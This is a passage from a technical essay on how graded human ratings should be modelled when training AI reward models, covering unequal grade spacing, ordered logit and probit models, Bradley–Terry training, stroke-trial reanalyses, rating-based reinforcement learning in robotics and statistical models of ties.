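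Kaiser and Lepinteur next reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 1,610 regressions and 28,522 coefficients. For each coefficient they calculated the smallest cost that would reverse its sign. About 60 per cent of the signs can be reversed if any order-preserving relabelling is allowed. The share falls to about 25 per cent if the cost can be no higher than the respondents' average of 0.15 to 0.20.

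Most of those coefficients are of little interest. About 81 per cent belong to control variables and were not reported in the original papers, and many are so close to zero that a small change reverses their sign. A plausible relabelling could reverse almost none of the coefficients that the papers discuss and that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In reward modelling, the counterpart of a near-zero coefficient would be a pair of responses with nearly equal average grades. These are the pairs that could be ranked wrongly if the grades are unevenly spaced, and the ones that best-of-N sampling has to choose between when all the candidates are good.

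The sizes of estimated effects are much less stable than their signs. Nine of the papers estimate the effects of both unemployment and income on life satisfaction, and economists use the ratio of the two to work out how much money would make up for losing a job. Across those papers, the average ratio ranges from −2 to −5 under plausible spacing. In a separate example with 1.2 million American responses, the compensation for unemployment is about $226,000 a year with equal steps, and ranges from $186,000 to $312,000 under plausible spacing.

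A reward model also contains such ratios. It may learn that a factual error lowers the reward as much as three paragraphs of padding, and reinforcement learning will then train the policy using that ratio. The evidence from wellbeing research suggests that the model will usually get the direction of each effect right, but that its ratios depend heavily on the assumption of equal steps.

Some of the headline figures changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, the share of signs reversible under plausible spacing was 18 per cent, rounded to 20. The set of papers and the 60 per cent figure hardly changed, but the upper limit on plausible costs rose from 0.15 to 0.20 after the slider task was redesigned. In the 2025 task, respondents who left the sliders alone were reporting equal steps, and respondents could also pick from ready-made curves. The average cost was only 0.105. The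 redesign used random starting positions, which removed the pull towards equal steps. Under plausible spacing, the ratio of unemployment to income ranged from 0 to −10 in the first version, and this range narrowed in the revision.

Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same problem outside wellbeing research. They reproduced 16 papers that used graded scales for trust, attitudes to risk, political preferences and other things, all published in the top five economics journals. When any spacing between grades was allowed, between 44 and 58 per cent of the signs could be reversed, compared with 41 per cent for wellbeing papers in the same journals.

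### The case for treating grades as numbers

Economists who analyse grades as numbers have a reasonable defence. Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Frijters showed in 2004 that ordered logit and probit models of life satisfaction give coefficients similar to those from ordinary regression. Kaiser and Lepinteur refitted ordered probits as ordinary regressions and found that no coefficient changed sign or gained or lost statistical significance, though ordered probits made up fewer than 2 per cent of the regressions they reproduced. T-tests on raw grades also did well in a comparison of methods for analysing stroke trials.

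A 2022 study by Kaiser and Oswald, which Kaiser and Lepinteur cite, also provides evidence from behaviour. It found that people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health has a nearly linear relationship with whether they later quit or move. If the chance of leaving rises steadily with how dissatisfied people actually are, the grades must be roughly evenly spaced.

Averaging many raters' grades also helps, because departures from equal spacing partly cancel when a step that is wide for one rater is narrow for another. In the slider task, differences in scale use were mostly idiosyncratic, with little connection to age, sex or income. The departures cancel less in a typical reward-modelling dataset, where three to five people grade each response.

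This defence works best when the question is whether something raises or lowers the average grade, which is what economists most often ask. An optimiser also uses the distances between grades. All of this evidence comes from people grading their own lives, mostly on scales with many points. Raters who grade chatbot answers follow written instructions that define each grade, which could make the steps more or less even.

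### Errors that survive equal steps

Psychologists have relied even more heavily than economists on methods that treat grades as numbers, which they call metric models. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the standard name for graded survey items. Every article they found that analysed ordinal data used a metric model.

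Liddell and Kruschke show that treating grades as numbers with equal steps can produce three kinds of error, even in a simple comparison of two groups. In a false alarm, the average grades differ although the average latent scores are equal. In a miss, the average grades are equal although the average latent scores differ. In an inversion, the group with the higher average latent score gets the lower average grade.

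All three can occur when the thresholds are evenly spaced. The table gives four groups of grades calculated from normally distributed latent scores, with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

| Group | Average latent score | Spread | Average grade | Compared with group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.62 | |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.93 | False alarm |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.30 | Inversion |
| 4 | 7.2 | 3 | 4.62 | Miss |

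This happens because the scale stops at 5. Opinions in group 3 vary widely, and raters with very high scores can record nothing above a 5, while those with low scores can still pull the average down. Group 1 loses less because its scores are closer together. The sign condition does not detect this, because group 1 has at least as many raters above each cut as group 3 does, so no relabelling of the grades would reverse the ranking.

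Collecting more grades of the same kind does not fix this. Liddell and Kruschke found that the errors remain when several ordinal items are averaged, and that similar errors affect interactions between factors and estimates of trends. They also found that no check within the metric analysis reliably reveals the problem, and they recommend ordered probit models instead. In the example above, an ordered probit would need to estimate a separate spread for each group, because assuming a common spread would also produce errors.

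Bond and Lang (2019) argued from similar reasoning that almost any finding based on graded scales can be reversed, but how often this happens in real data is a separate question. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested for one part of the problem, differences hidden inside a single grade, by having people grade their satisfaction both in whole numbers and on a nearly continuous scale. The two measures gave very similar results, and only 2 of 42 coefficients showed signs of serious distortion. But a continuous scale with the same end points cannot measure differences beyond them. In the running example, more than 60 per cent of raters gave each response the top grade, so much of the relevant difference could lie above the top of the scale.

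### Missing real differences between systems

Metric models also reduce statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. This matters when researchers compare language systems by asking people to grade their output, because such studies tend to be small, the systems are often close in quality, and raters disagree. Howcroft and Rieser cite an earlier review which found that up to 84 per cent of recent papers in the field had treated Likert scales as having equal steps.

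To measure the loss, they fitted ordered probit models to existing sets of human grades for machine-written text, such as summaries, chat replies and restaurant descriptions. They used the fitted models to simulate new studies comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system, 3 or 10 grades per text and differences of various sizes between the systems. They then analysed each simulated study with both a linear and an ordinal model, each of which allowed for differences between raters and between texts.

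The ordinal analysis detected the difference more often than the linear analysis in every setting, and its advantage was largest for small differences and noisy raters. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear analysis with 100. A typical study of the time used about 100 texts and four raters. In the simulations, a study with 100 texts and three grades per text had an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of typical size only if it used the ordinal model or its raters were unusually consistent.

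The simulated grades came from an ordered probit, so the ordinal analysis used the correct model. Real grades would probably show a smaller gain. The individual power estimates are also rough, because each setting had only 100 simulated studies. Still, switching to an ordinal analysis adds no grading cost, while doubling the number of texts means paying for twice as many grades.

### Regression against Bradley–Terry training

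A regression model learns from one response at a time, but users of reward models mostly want to know which of two responses is better. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a reason to expect that a model that predicts grades well will also compare responses well. If each predicted grade is close to the true one, the predicted difference between two responses must be close to the true difference. The average error in the difference is at most twice the square root of the mean squared error of the grades, so a mean squared error of 0.25 allows an average error of up to one full grade point.

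The paper then links this to Bradley–Terry by assuming that the probability of preferring a response is the logistic function of the true difference in grades. A response that is one grade higher therefore always has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, whether the grades are 2 and 3 or 4 and 5. This repeats the equal-steps assumption and adds a fixed conversion from grade differences to preference probabilities. The bound is also too loose to be of much use for close pairs.

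Experiments give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare the two methods on the same prompts and responses, but no public dataset had suitable labels for both. Each HelpSteer2 rater had graded both responses to a prompt and then chosen one of six comparisons, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". The researchers released these comparisons and trained reward models on top of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

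| Training method | Labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | Grades | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | Grades | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | Comparisons, direction and strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted Bradley–Terry | Both | 93.7 |

Regression beat plain Bradley–Terry by 1.5 points, but the lead shrank to 0.3 points when Bradley–Terry training accounted for how strongly raters preferred one response. A gap that small could easily be chance on a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels.

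Grades and comparisons contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness grade, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such preferences. This may explain why training on grades first and comparisons second worked best, although the combined model also had more training.

Training each method on labels collected for it is fair to both, but it means that the labels differed as well as the loss function. The researchers dropped the 10 per cent of comparison tasks on which raters disagreed most and a further 22 per cent that averaged out to a tie. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for the remaining comparisons and 0.79 for the helpfulness grades. Bradley–Terry training therefore had cleaner labels but fewer prompts (6,766). A regression can learn from a tied pair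 because each response has its own grade.

Converting the grades into preferences and training both models on those preferences would test the loss more cleanly. Wang and colleagues tried this conversion in early experiments, but it produced comparatively weak Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that raters who grade responses one at a time pay less attention to the small differences that a comparison reveals.

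Ahrabian and colleagues applied both methods to 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, again using HelpSteer2 grades for regression and the matching comparisons for Bradley–Terry. They wanted to know which base model to build on, so they compared each model with a Llama model of similar size trained by the same method. The best alternatives scored 3 to 14 per cent higher, a larger gap than between regression and Bradley–Terry in the earlier experiment.

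A direct comparison of the two methods in this study would be hard to interpret because their set-ups differed in more than the loss. The regression model was trained for two passes through its data and the Bradley–Terry model for one. The Bradley–Terry loss was also the plain version, which ignores strength of preference.

The regression models had another advantage, because the researchers tuned their final scores on human preferences after training the models on grades. They predicted five attributes, including correctness, coherence and verbosity, but RewardBench needs a single score. The researchers therefore searched for the weighted sum of the five that most often picked the preferred response in a validation set of human comparisons.

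Neither experiment included an ordinal model trained on the same grades, so neither shows how regression compares with one. RewardBench also checks only which of two responses scores higher, so a reward model could compress the scores of all good responses into the range from 4.8 to 5 without lowering its benchmark result.

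## Grades as ordered categories with latent thresholds

A cumulative link model gives each response one number, as a regression reward model does, but that number lies on an unbounded latent scale. The model learns from the data where each grade begins on that scale.

### From latent scores to grade probabilities

Let s be the reward model's output for a response, which stands for the response's typical latent score. For a particular rater on a particular day,

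latent score = s + noise

With K grades there are K − 1 thresholds, θ(1) to θ(K − 1), running from lowest to highest. The rater gives grade k or lower when the latent score is no higher than θ(k), which happens when the noise is no greater than θ(k) − s. If F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, then

P(grade ≤ k) = F(θ(k) − s)

The probability of exactly k is the probability of k or lower minus the probability of k − 1 or lower:

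P(grade = k) = F(θ(k) − s) − F(θ(k − 1) − s)

For the lowest grade the second term is 0, and for the highest grade the first term is 1.

Choosing F means choosing a shape for the noise. Christensen lists five standard shapes in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal*. Logistic noise gives the ordered logit, with F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and normal noise gives the ordered probit. Two others are skewed. The fifth, the Cauchy distribution, has heavy tails, so grades far from the typical one are more common.

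In an ordered logit with thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 0, a response with a score of 0.5 has differences θ(k) − s of −3.5, −2.5, −1.5 and −0.5. F maps these to cumulative probabilities of about 0.03, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.38. Subtracting each from the next, with 0 before the first and 1 after the last, gives probabilities of about 0.03, 0.05, 0.11, 0.20 and 0.62 for grades 1 to 5. If the score rises to 1.5, the probability of a 5 rises to 0.82 and every other grade becomes less likely.

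### Learning the scores and the thresholds together

The log-likelihood adds up one term for each label y in the dataset:

log-likelihood = sum of log[F(θ(y) − s) − F(θ(y − 1) − s)]

In the example, a label of 5 contributes log 0.62, or −0.47, and a label of 1 contributes −3.53. Training simultaneously adjusts the thresholds and the network that produces s.

The thresholds have to stay in order. If an update moved θ(2) below θ(1), grade 2 would have a negative probability and the logarithm would not exist. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by learning the first threshold and the logarithms of the gaps:

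θ(1) = a(1), and θ(k) = θ(k − 1) + exp(a(k)) for every later threshold

The optimiser can give the a's any values, because the exponential of any number is positive. In the example, a(1) is −3 and the other three are 0, which gives each of their segments a width of exp(0) = 1. If raters rarely use grade 2, a(2) might fall to −5, which shrinks that grade's segment to 0.007.

The zero point and unit of the score are set by convention. Only the differences between scores and thresholds matter, just as only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so software usually leaves the constant term out of the score. The size of the noise can't be estimated from the grades either, so the analyst fixes it, and that choice sets the unit.

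Christensen's software can also force the gaps between thresholds to be equal, which leaves only two threshold parameters however many grades there are. An analyst can fit the model both ways and compare the likelihoods. If the free thresholds fit much better, the grades are unevenly spaced, at least relative to the assumed noise. This test isn't possible with regression on grade numbers. Even with equal gaps, the model differs from such a regression because the average grade still flattens out near the ends of the scale.

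### How far each grade moves the score

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to s gives the direction and strength with which one label moves a response's score. Write U for F(upper threshold − s) and L for F(lower threshold − s), where the two thresholds are those on either side of the observed grade. The label's probability is U − L. Write f for the slope of F. Raising s lowers both U and L, so the gradient is

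[f(lower threshold − s) − f(upper threshold − s)] / (U − L)

For logistic noise the slope is F × (1 − F), so the numerator is L(1 − L) − U(1 − U), which factors into (U − L)(U + L − 1). The U − L cancels and leaves

gradient = U + L − 1

L is the predicted probability of a lower grade than the one observed, and 1 − U is the predicted probability of a higher one. The gradient is therefore L − (1 − U), so a grade raises the score when the model assigned more probability to lower grades than to higher ones, and lowers it when the model assigned less.

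The table applies this to the example. For comparison, the last row gives the negative gradient of the squared error for a regression that predicts the same average grade, 4.33.

| Observed grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Log loss | 3.53 | 3.07 | 2.24 | 1.63 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, ordered logit | −0.97 | −0.89 | −0.74 | −0.44 | +0.38 |
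| Gradient, squared error | −6.67 | −4.67 | −2.67 | −0.67 | +1.33 |

The two rows have different units, so values are comparable only within a row. Under squared error, a single grade of 1 pulls the reward down five times as hard as a 5 pulls it up, compared with 2.6 times in the ordered logit. The ordered logit's gradient always lies between −1 and 1, while the squared-error gradient keeps growing with the gap between the predicted reward and the grade. A rater who clicks 1 by mistake on an excellent response therefore has a limited effect on an ordered logit.

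Regression and ordered logit also treat top grades differently. If a regression model predicts 5.5 and the rater gives a 5, training lowers the predicted reward. In an ordered logit, a 5 always raises the score because the top segment has no upper limit, but the increase shrinks as the score grows. At a score of 3, the gradient is only 0.05. If every rater gives a response a 5, the likelihood keeps rising with the score, so no finite score maximizes it. The weights that the response shares with other responses restrain its score, as does any penalty on large values.

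The limit of 1 on the gradient's size comes from the logistic shape, not the thresholds. With an ordered probit whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, the same score and thresholds give a gradient of −3.75 for a grade of 1. Far from the threshold, the probit gradient grows almost in proportion to the distance, as it does under squared error. The choice between logit and probit therefore matters more for a reward model trained on some careless labels than it does in economics, where researchers often treat the two as interchangeable because they fit most data about equally well.

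### Other ways a rater might choose a grade

The cumulative model describes a rater who forms one overall impression and reports the segment it falls in. Two other families of ordinal models describe different rating behaviour.

A sequential model describes a rater who works up the scale and stops at the first test the response fails. Suppose the instructions read: give a 1 if the response is unsafe; otherwise a 2 if it is wrong; otherwise a 3 if it is incomplete; and so on. Each step has its own noise and its own threshold, and the probability of a 3 is the probability of passing the first two tests and failing the third:

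P(grade = 3) = [1 − F(θ(1) − s)] × [1 − F(θ(2) − s)] × F(θ(3) − s)

These thresholds need not be in order, because a later test can be easier than an earlier one.

An adjacent-category model sets the probability of grade k, given that the grade is either k or k + 1, to F(θ(k) − s). With logistic F, this is the softmax classifier restricted so that all grades share one list of weights instead of each having its own. The shared list is multiplied by 0 for the lowest grade, 1 for the next, then 2, 3 and 4. A rater who works this way is harder to imagine, and analysts mostly choose the model for its mathematical convenience.

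The same score and thresholds give different predictions in each model:

| Probability of grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Sequential | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Adjacent-category | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Each model would of course learn its own thresholds, and the fitted predictions would be closer together than these.

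The cumulative model is the natural choice for most grading of chatbot responses, unless the instructions are a checklist. Merging two neighbouring grades in this model removes a threshold and leaves every score unchanged, so one model can learn from both a five-point and a three-point dataset by giving each its own thresholds. The other two models do not generally keep their form when grades are merged.

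### The all-threshold loss

Computing the likelihood means subtracting two values of F that may be nearly equal, which can cause numerical problems. In 2005 Rennie and Srebro proposed losses that avoid the subtraction. These losses penalise a score for being on the wrong side of a threshold, without assigning a probability to each grade.

The all-threshold loss sums a penalty over all four thresholds. If the rater gave a 4, the score should be above the first three thresholds and below the fourth. With a logistic penalty, the penalty at each threshold is −log F(margin), where the margin is the distance from the score to the threshold, taken as negative if the score is on the wrong side. In the running example, the loss is 0.78 for a grade of 5 and 8.78 for a grade of 1, compared with 0.47 and 3.53 for the ordered logit.

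Differentiating the sum gives a simple result. The score moves in proportion to

observed grade − expected grade

where the expected grade is the one that the ordered logit would predict from the same score and thresholds. A 5 moves the score by +0.67 and a 1 by −3.33, exactly half the squared-error figures. So although the loss never uses the grade numbers as quantities, its effect on the score is to count the miss in grade points. The limit on the gradient is 4 for a five-point scale, instead of 1, which makes the loss more sensitive to large misses and also to careless labels.

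Rennie and Srebro's other proposal, the immediate-threshold loss, uses only the two thresholds that bound the observed grade. Afsharrad and colleagues left it out of their experiments because Rennie and Srebro had found that it performed worse. With logistic penalties, however, the ordered logit's loss equals the immediate-threshold loss plus a term that depends only on the gap between the two thresholds and keeps them from coinciding. The two losses therefore have the same gradient with respect to the score, U + L − 1, and any difference in performance must come from how they place the thresholds.

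Afsharrad and colleagues tested the all-threshold loss on graded comparisons, where the latent score is the difference between two rewards. They trained three base models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and evaluated them on two benchmarks. In nine of the twelve comparisons, the all-threshold loss scored below their best method, which used the likelihood and forced the thresholds to be symmetric around zero. They conclude that the all-threshold loss is generally weaker, but they trained it without the symmetry constraint, so these comparisons changed both the loss and the constraint. Compared with the likelihood without symmetry, the all-threshold loss scored higher in all six comparisons on HelpSteer2 and lower in all six on HelpSteer3. On this evidence, the choice of dataset matters more than the choice of loss.

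### How much information the order carries

Medical statisticians have measured what researchers lose by ignoring the order of grades or collapsing them into two groups. Stroke trials often record each patient's recovery on the modified Rankin scale, which has seven grades from no symptoms to death. Many trials reduce these grades to two groups, such as "independent" and "dependent or dead", but the dividing point varies between trials. A trial of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase found no effect when it compared the best two grades with the rest, but a later analysis that moved the dividing point by one grade found a benefit.

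In *Can we improve the statistical analysis of stroke trials?*, Bath, Gray and colleagues reanalysed 55 datasets from 47 trials, with 54,173 patients. They chose treatments that had shown benefit or harm, either in the trial or in a pooled analysis, so there was usually a real effect to find. They applied 16 statistical tests to each dataset and ranked the tests by how strongly they detected the effect, with a lower average rank being better.

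| Method | What it keeps of the scale | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit | All grades, in order | 6.11 |
| t-test | All grades, as numbers | 6.51 |
| Wilcoxon test | All grades, in order | 7.31 |
| Ordered logit | Four ordered groups | 7.50 |
| Ordered logit | Three ordered groups | 7.92 |
| Chi-square test | Two groups | 8.87 to 9.98 |
| Chi-square test | Three or four unordered groups | 9.96 to 10.02 |

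The bottom row shows the nominal reading, which keeps three or four groups but ignores their order. It did no better than the worst two-group split. The ordered logit performed steadily worse as the researchers merged grades. It found a statistically significant effect in 14 of 54 datasets, compared with 5 for the split between excellent outcomes and all others.

The t-test performed almost as well as the ordered logit, even though the t-test's assumption of normally distributed outcomes failed in most of the trials. The ordered logit's assumption that treatment shifts the odds equally at every cut (proportional odds) failed in 8 of the 55 datasets. So for detecting whether a treatment helps, using the whole scale matters much more than whether the analyst analyzes it as ordinal or cardinal. The study does not test whether ordinal and cardinal analyses give similar estimates of the size of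 the effect.

Ranks also show only which test came out ahead, not by how much. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, cite a direct measure from Armstrong and Sloan, who found that reducing an ordinal outcome to two groups raises the variance of the estimated effect by 25 to 50 per cent, so a study would need 25 to 50 per cent more patients to compensate. Armstrong and Sloan's own summary is more favourable to the two-group split. It can keep more than 75 per cent of the efficiency in some realistic situations, but only when the cut is close to the best point. In their data on chest X-rays of workers exposed to mineral fibres, the two-group and ordinal analyses gave much the same answer.

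In the ordered logit, how much information a two-category label carries about the score depends heavily on where the grades are cut. The average squared gradient measures this information. For the example response, whose score is 0.5, the full grade carries 0.250. Recording only whether the grade was a 5 keeps 0.235, or 94 per cent. Recording only whether it was above 3 keeps 60 per cent, and recording only whether it was above 1 keeps 11 per cent.

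A single well-chosen cut can work for a clinical trial because the two groups of patients usually have similar outcomes, but a reward model has to score responses of very different quality. The cut between grades 4 and 5 keeps 94 per cent of the information about this response but only 23 per cent of the information about a response with a score of −2.5. Developers who turn grades into "good" and "bad" labels therefore lose little information about responses near the cut and most of the information about the rest.

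### Ordinal labels in robotics

Robotics researchers used threshold models to learn rewards from single grades before developers of language models did. Someone walking in a robotic exoskeleton cannot write down a formula for comfort, but can say that one gait felt good and another bad. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents software that uses a person's feedback to search for the best settings of such a robot, for example the step length and speed of its gait.

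The software accepts grades, pairwise preferences and suggestions such as "I would prefer a faster gait". All three depend on the same unobserved reward for each setting. The threshold formula gives the probability of each grade, with the distance from each threshold divided by a noise parameter. A Bradley–Terry formula with its own noise parameter gives the probability of each preference. Multiplying the probabilities gives one likelihood for all the feedback. A larger noise parameter reduces the influence of each label. Tucker and colleagues set the noise higher for grades than for preferences because earlier work had found numerical scores less reliable than comparisons.

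In simulations with 50 runs per condition, each added type of feedback reduced the error. The simulated grades came from the same threshold formula that the software assumes, so this shows that grades add information when the model is right, but not that real users' grades fit the model.

Grades can also reduce the time the person in the exoskeleton spends in uncomfortable gaits during the search. A threshold marks a fixed point on the reward scale, such as the boundary between "bad" and "neutral", so the software can avoid settings that probably fall below it. Preferences alone cannot support this, because they show that one gait is better than another but not whether both are unpleasant.

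### Rating-based reinforcement learning

The same limitation of preferences motivated *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), in which simulated robots were trained to run, swim or do a backflip. A person grades clips of one or two seconds. The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. The sum of these rewards, with later ones counting slightly less, is the clip's return, which serves as the latent score.

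White and colleagues rescale the returns to run from 0 to 1 and divide that range at class boundaries B. They sort the clips by predicted return and place the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there, rather than learning the boundaries by maximum likelihood. If someone graded ten clips and called five bad, three fair and two good, the boundaries lie halfway between the fifth and sixth predicted returns and halfway between the eighth and ninth. This adapts to strict and lenient raters, but it matches only the number of clips in each class, so getting the right clips into each class is left to the loss.

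The probability that a clip with return R belongs to class i is proportional to

exp[−k × (R − B(i)) × (R − B(i + 1))]

where B(i) and B(i + 1) are the class's lower and upper boundaries and k controls how noisy the rater is. Dividing the probabilities of two neighbouring classes shows what kind of model this is:

log odds of class i + 1 over class i = k × (B(i + 2) − B(i)) × (R − B(i + 1))

Two adjacent classes are equally probable at their shared boundary, and the higher class is the more probable of the two above it. This is an adjacent-category model that also separates wide classes more sharply than narrow ones. White and colleagues describe each class as most probable at its midpoint, which is roughly true only of the middle classes. The top class keeps getting more probable as the return rises to 1, and the bottom class does so as the return falls to 0.

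In the main human study, 20 people who were new to the tasks spent 30 minutes grading clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave 14.0 grades or 8.7 comparisons a minute, and found grading less demanding. The robots trained on grades did as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. Grading was faster because each grade required watching one clip instead of two. People watched more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when grading (14.0).

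The participants used only two grades, so the study compares good-or-bad ratings with choices between two options and does not test whether a longer scale helps. White and colleagues separately tested different numbers of rating classes, with mixed results. With simulated raters, more classes improved training on a walking task but worsened it on a task with a four-legged robot. When one of the researchers graded clips of a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, with three runs for each number.

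The method was also sensitive to its settings. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a work in progress, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) varied the noise parameter k with simulated raters. On the four-legged task with six classes, the robot's average score ranged from 228 to 478 depending on k, although it also varied a great deal between runs. On the running task with two classes, changing the neural network's activation function raised the score from 130 to almost 300. They also tried a formula based on the squared distance from the middle of each class, which gives the same probabilities as the original when all the classes are equally wide.

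### Learning from ranks without thresholds

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that has no boundaries and uses only the order of the grades. At each training step, R4 draws one clip from each grade, predicts the clips' returns and ranks the clips by those predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade, with both counted from 0. If clips with grades 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next and have no useful gradient, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

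Kharyal and colleagues criticise rating-based reinforcement learning for pulling all the clips in a class towards one return. Clips with the same grade differ in quality, so even the rater's true reward function might not minimise the method's loss. This is correct for the middle classes, but it is equally true of an ordered logit. When the thresholds are fixed, a grade of 3 moves the score towards the midpoint between the second and third thresholds. Whether this is a fault depends on how noisy the grades are. If a rater might easily have chosen 2 or 4, the midpoint is a sensible guess from a single label, and labels on similar clips can shift that guess.

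R4's theoretical guarantee assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function, that every clip's grade reflects its true return without noise, and that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the rater's function. Under these assumptions, Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it correctly orders every pair of clips with different grades. The proof also covers smooth ranks that are slightly inaccurate.

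The guarantee covers only the order of rewards. A reward function can satisfy it whether the gap between "good" and "neutral" is tiny or huge, although reinforcement learning could treat the two cases very differently. A threshold model also estimates distances, using its assumption about noise, which implies that two responses have close scores if raters often confuse their grades. R4 makes no such assumption, so the distances it learns depend on the network, the smoothing and the course of training.

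Kharyal and colleagues also analyse noisy grades. The best rank for a clip is then its average grade, so the clips are ordered correctly as long as better clips get higher grades on average. This means that with noisy grades, R4 fits the same quantity as a regression on grade numbers. The analysis omits the effect of drawing one clip per grade, which could be large. In the human study, some participants used a grade only once, and that clip would appear in every training step, even if its grade was doubtful.

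With simulated grades and a fixed set of clips, R4 learned faster or performed better at the end of training than rating-based reinforcement learning on all three tasks. This is the cleanest comparison, because only the loss changed. When the robot collected feedback during training, R4 learned faster than rating-based reinforcement learning and three preference-based methods on three of six tasks, and finished with higher returns on four. In those runs R4 also used its own methods for scheduling feedback requests and choosing clips, though removing both made little difference on two of the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

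In the human study, eight people graded clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both, and training used 100 grades from each person. They chose their own scales of 4 to 12 grades and could add a new grade for clips outside the range they had used. On the hopping task, robots trained with R4 reached an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for rating-based reinforcement learning. On the arm task, where closer to zero is better, the figures were −28 and −45. Both differences were statistically significant, but Kharyal and colleagues trained only one alternative on these human grades, rating-based reinforcement learning, which performs worse as the number of grades rises. Comparing R4 with an ordered logit that learns separate thresholds for each person would have been a stronger test.

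## Graded comparisons between two responses

The threshold model for single grades also works for graded comparisons, with one change: the score becomes the difference between two rewards.

### Bradley–Terry as a threshold model

Let d be the reward of response A minus the reward of response B. Suppose a rater's impression of the pair is d plus logistic noise, and the rater picks A when the impression is above zero. Then

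P(A preferred) = 1 − F(0 − d) = F(d)

where F is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who trains with Bradley–Terry is therefore already using an ordered logit, with two labels and one threshold fixed at zero. Normal noise in place of logistic noise gives Thurstone's model.

One binary label gives very little information about the size of d. A rater picks A 62 per cent of the time when d is 0.5 and 99 per cent of the time when d is 5, so a single vote for A is unsurprising in both cases. Bradley–Terry training can learn the size only from how consistently raters choose the same side on this pair and similar ones. A rater who also says "much better" provides some information about the size directly.

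### Ties

In 1967 Rao and Kupper replaced the single cut with a band from −t to t. A rater whose impression falls inside the band calls the pair a tie:

P(A better) = F(d − t), P(B better) = F(−d − t), and P(tie) is the remainder

In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) fits the version with normal noise to a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six foreign universities two at a time. London's estimated score exceeds Paris's by 0.43, and the band for no preference runs from −0.15 to 0.15. The model predicts that 61 per cent of students prefer London, 28 per cent prefer Paris and 11 per cent have no preference. The actual figures were 61, 30 and 9 per cent.

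The model fits other pairs in the survey less well. Barcelona and St. Gallen have almost the same estimated lead over Milan, so the model predicts about 12 per cent ties when either is compared with Milan. But 22 per cent of students had no preference between Barcelona and Milan, compared with 9 per cent for St. Gallen and Milan. The frequency of ties evidently depends on more than the gap in scores.

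Davidson proposed a different tie model in 1970. In it, the probabilities of "A better", "tie" and "B better" are in the ratio

exp(d/2) : ν : exp(−d/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. This is the adjacent-category model with three labels. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that it separates two questions, whether the rater has a preference and which response the rater prefers. The odds of A over B are exp(d) whatever ν is, so allowing ties leaves those odds alone. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) connects this property to Luce's choice axiom, which requires that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer.

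The difference matters when developers throw ties away. Bradley–Terry training on the remaining pairs still recovers d if raters follow Davidson's model, but not if they follow Rao and Kupper's. For example, under Rao and Kupper's model with t = 1 and d = 1, raters prefer A 50 per cent of the time, prefer B 12 per cent and call a tie 38 per cent. Without the ties, A wins 81 per cent of comparisons, and the learned difference is 1.43 instead of 1.

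Forbidding ties has the opposite effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that raters who would have called a tie choose a response at random. In the same example, A then wins 69 per cent of comparisons and the learned difference shrinks to 0.80. They prove that the shrinkage always occurs and never exceeds a limit, which works out as log cosh(t), or 0.43 here. Close pairs lose about a fifth of their difference, while a pair with d = 4 loses a tenth. To correct for this, they subtract the predicted shrinkage inside the loss. Their experiments used ties labelled by language models because datasets with human-labelled ties were scarce.

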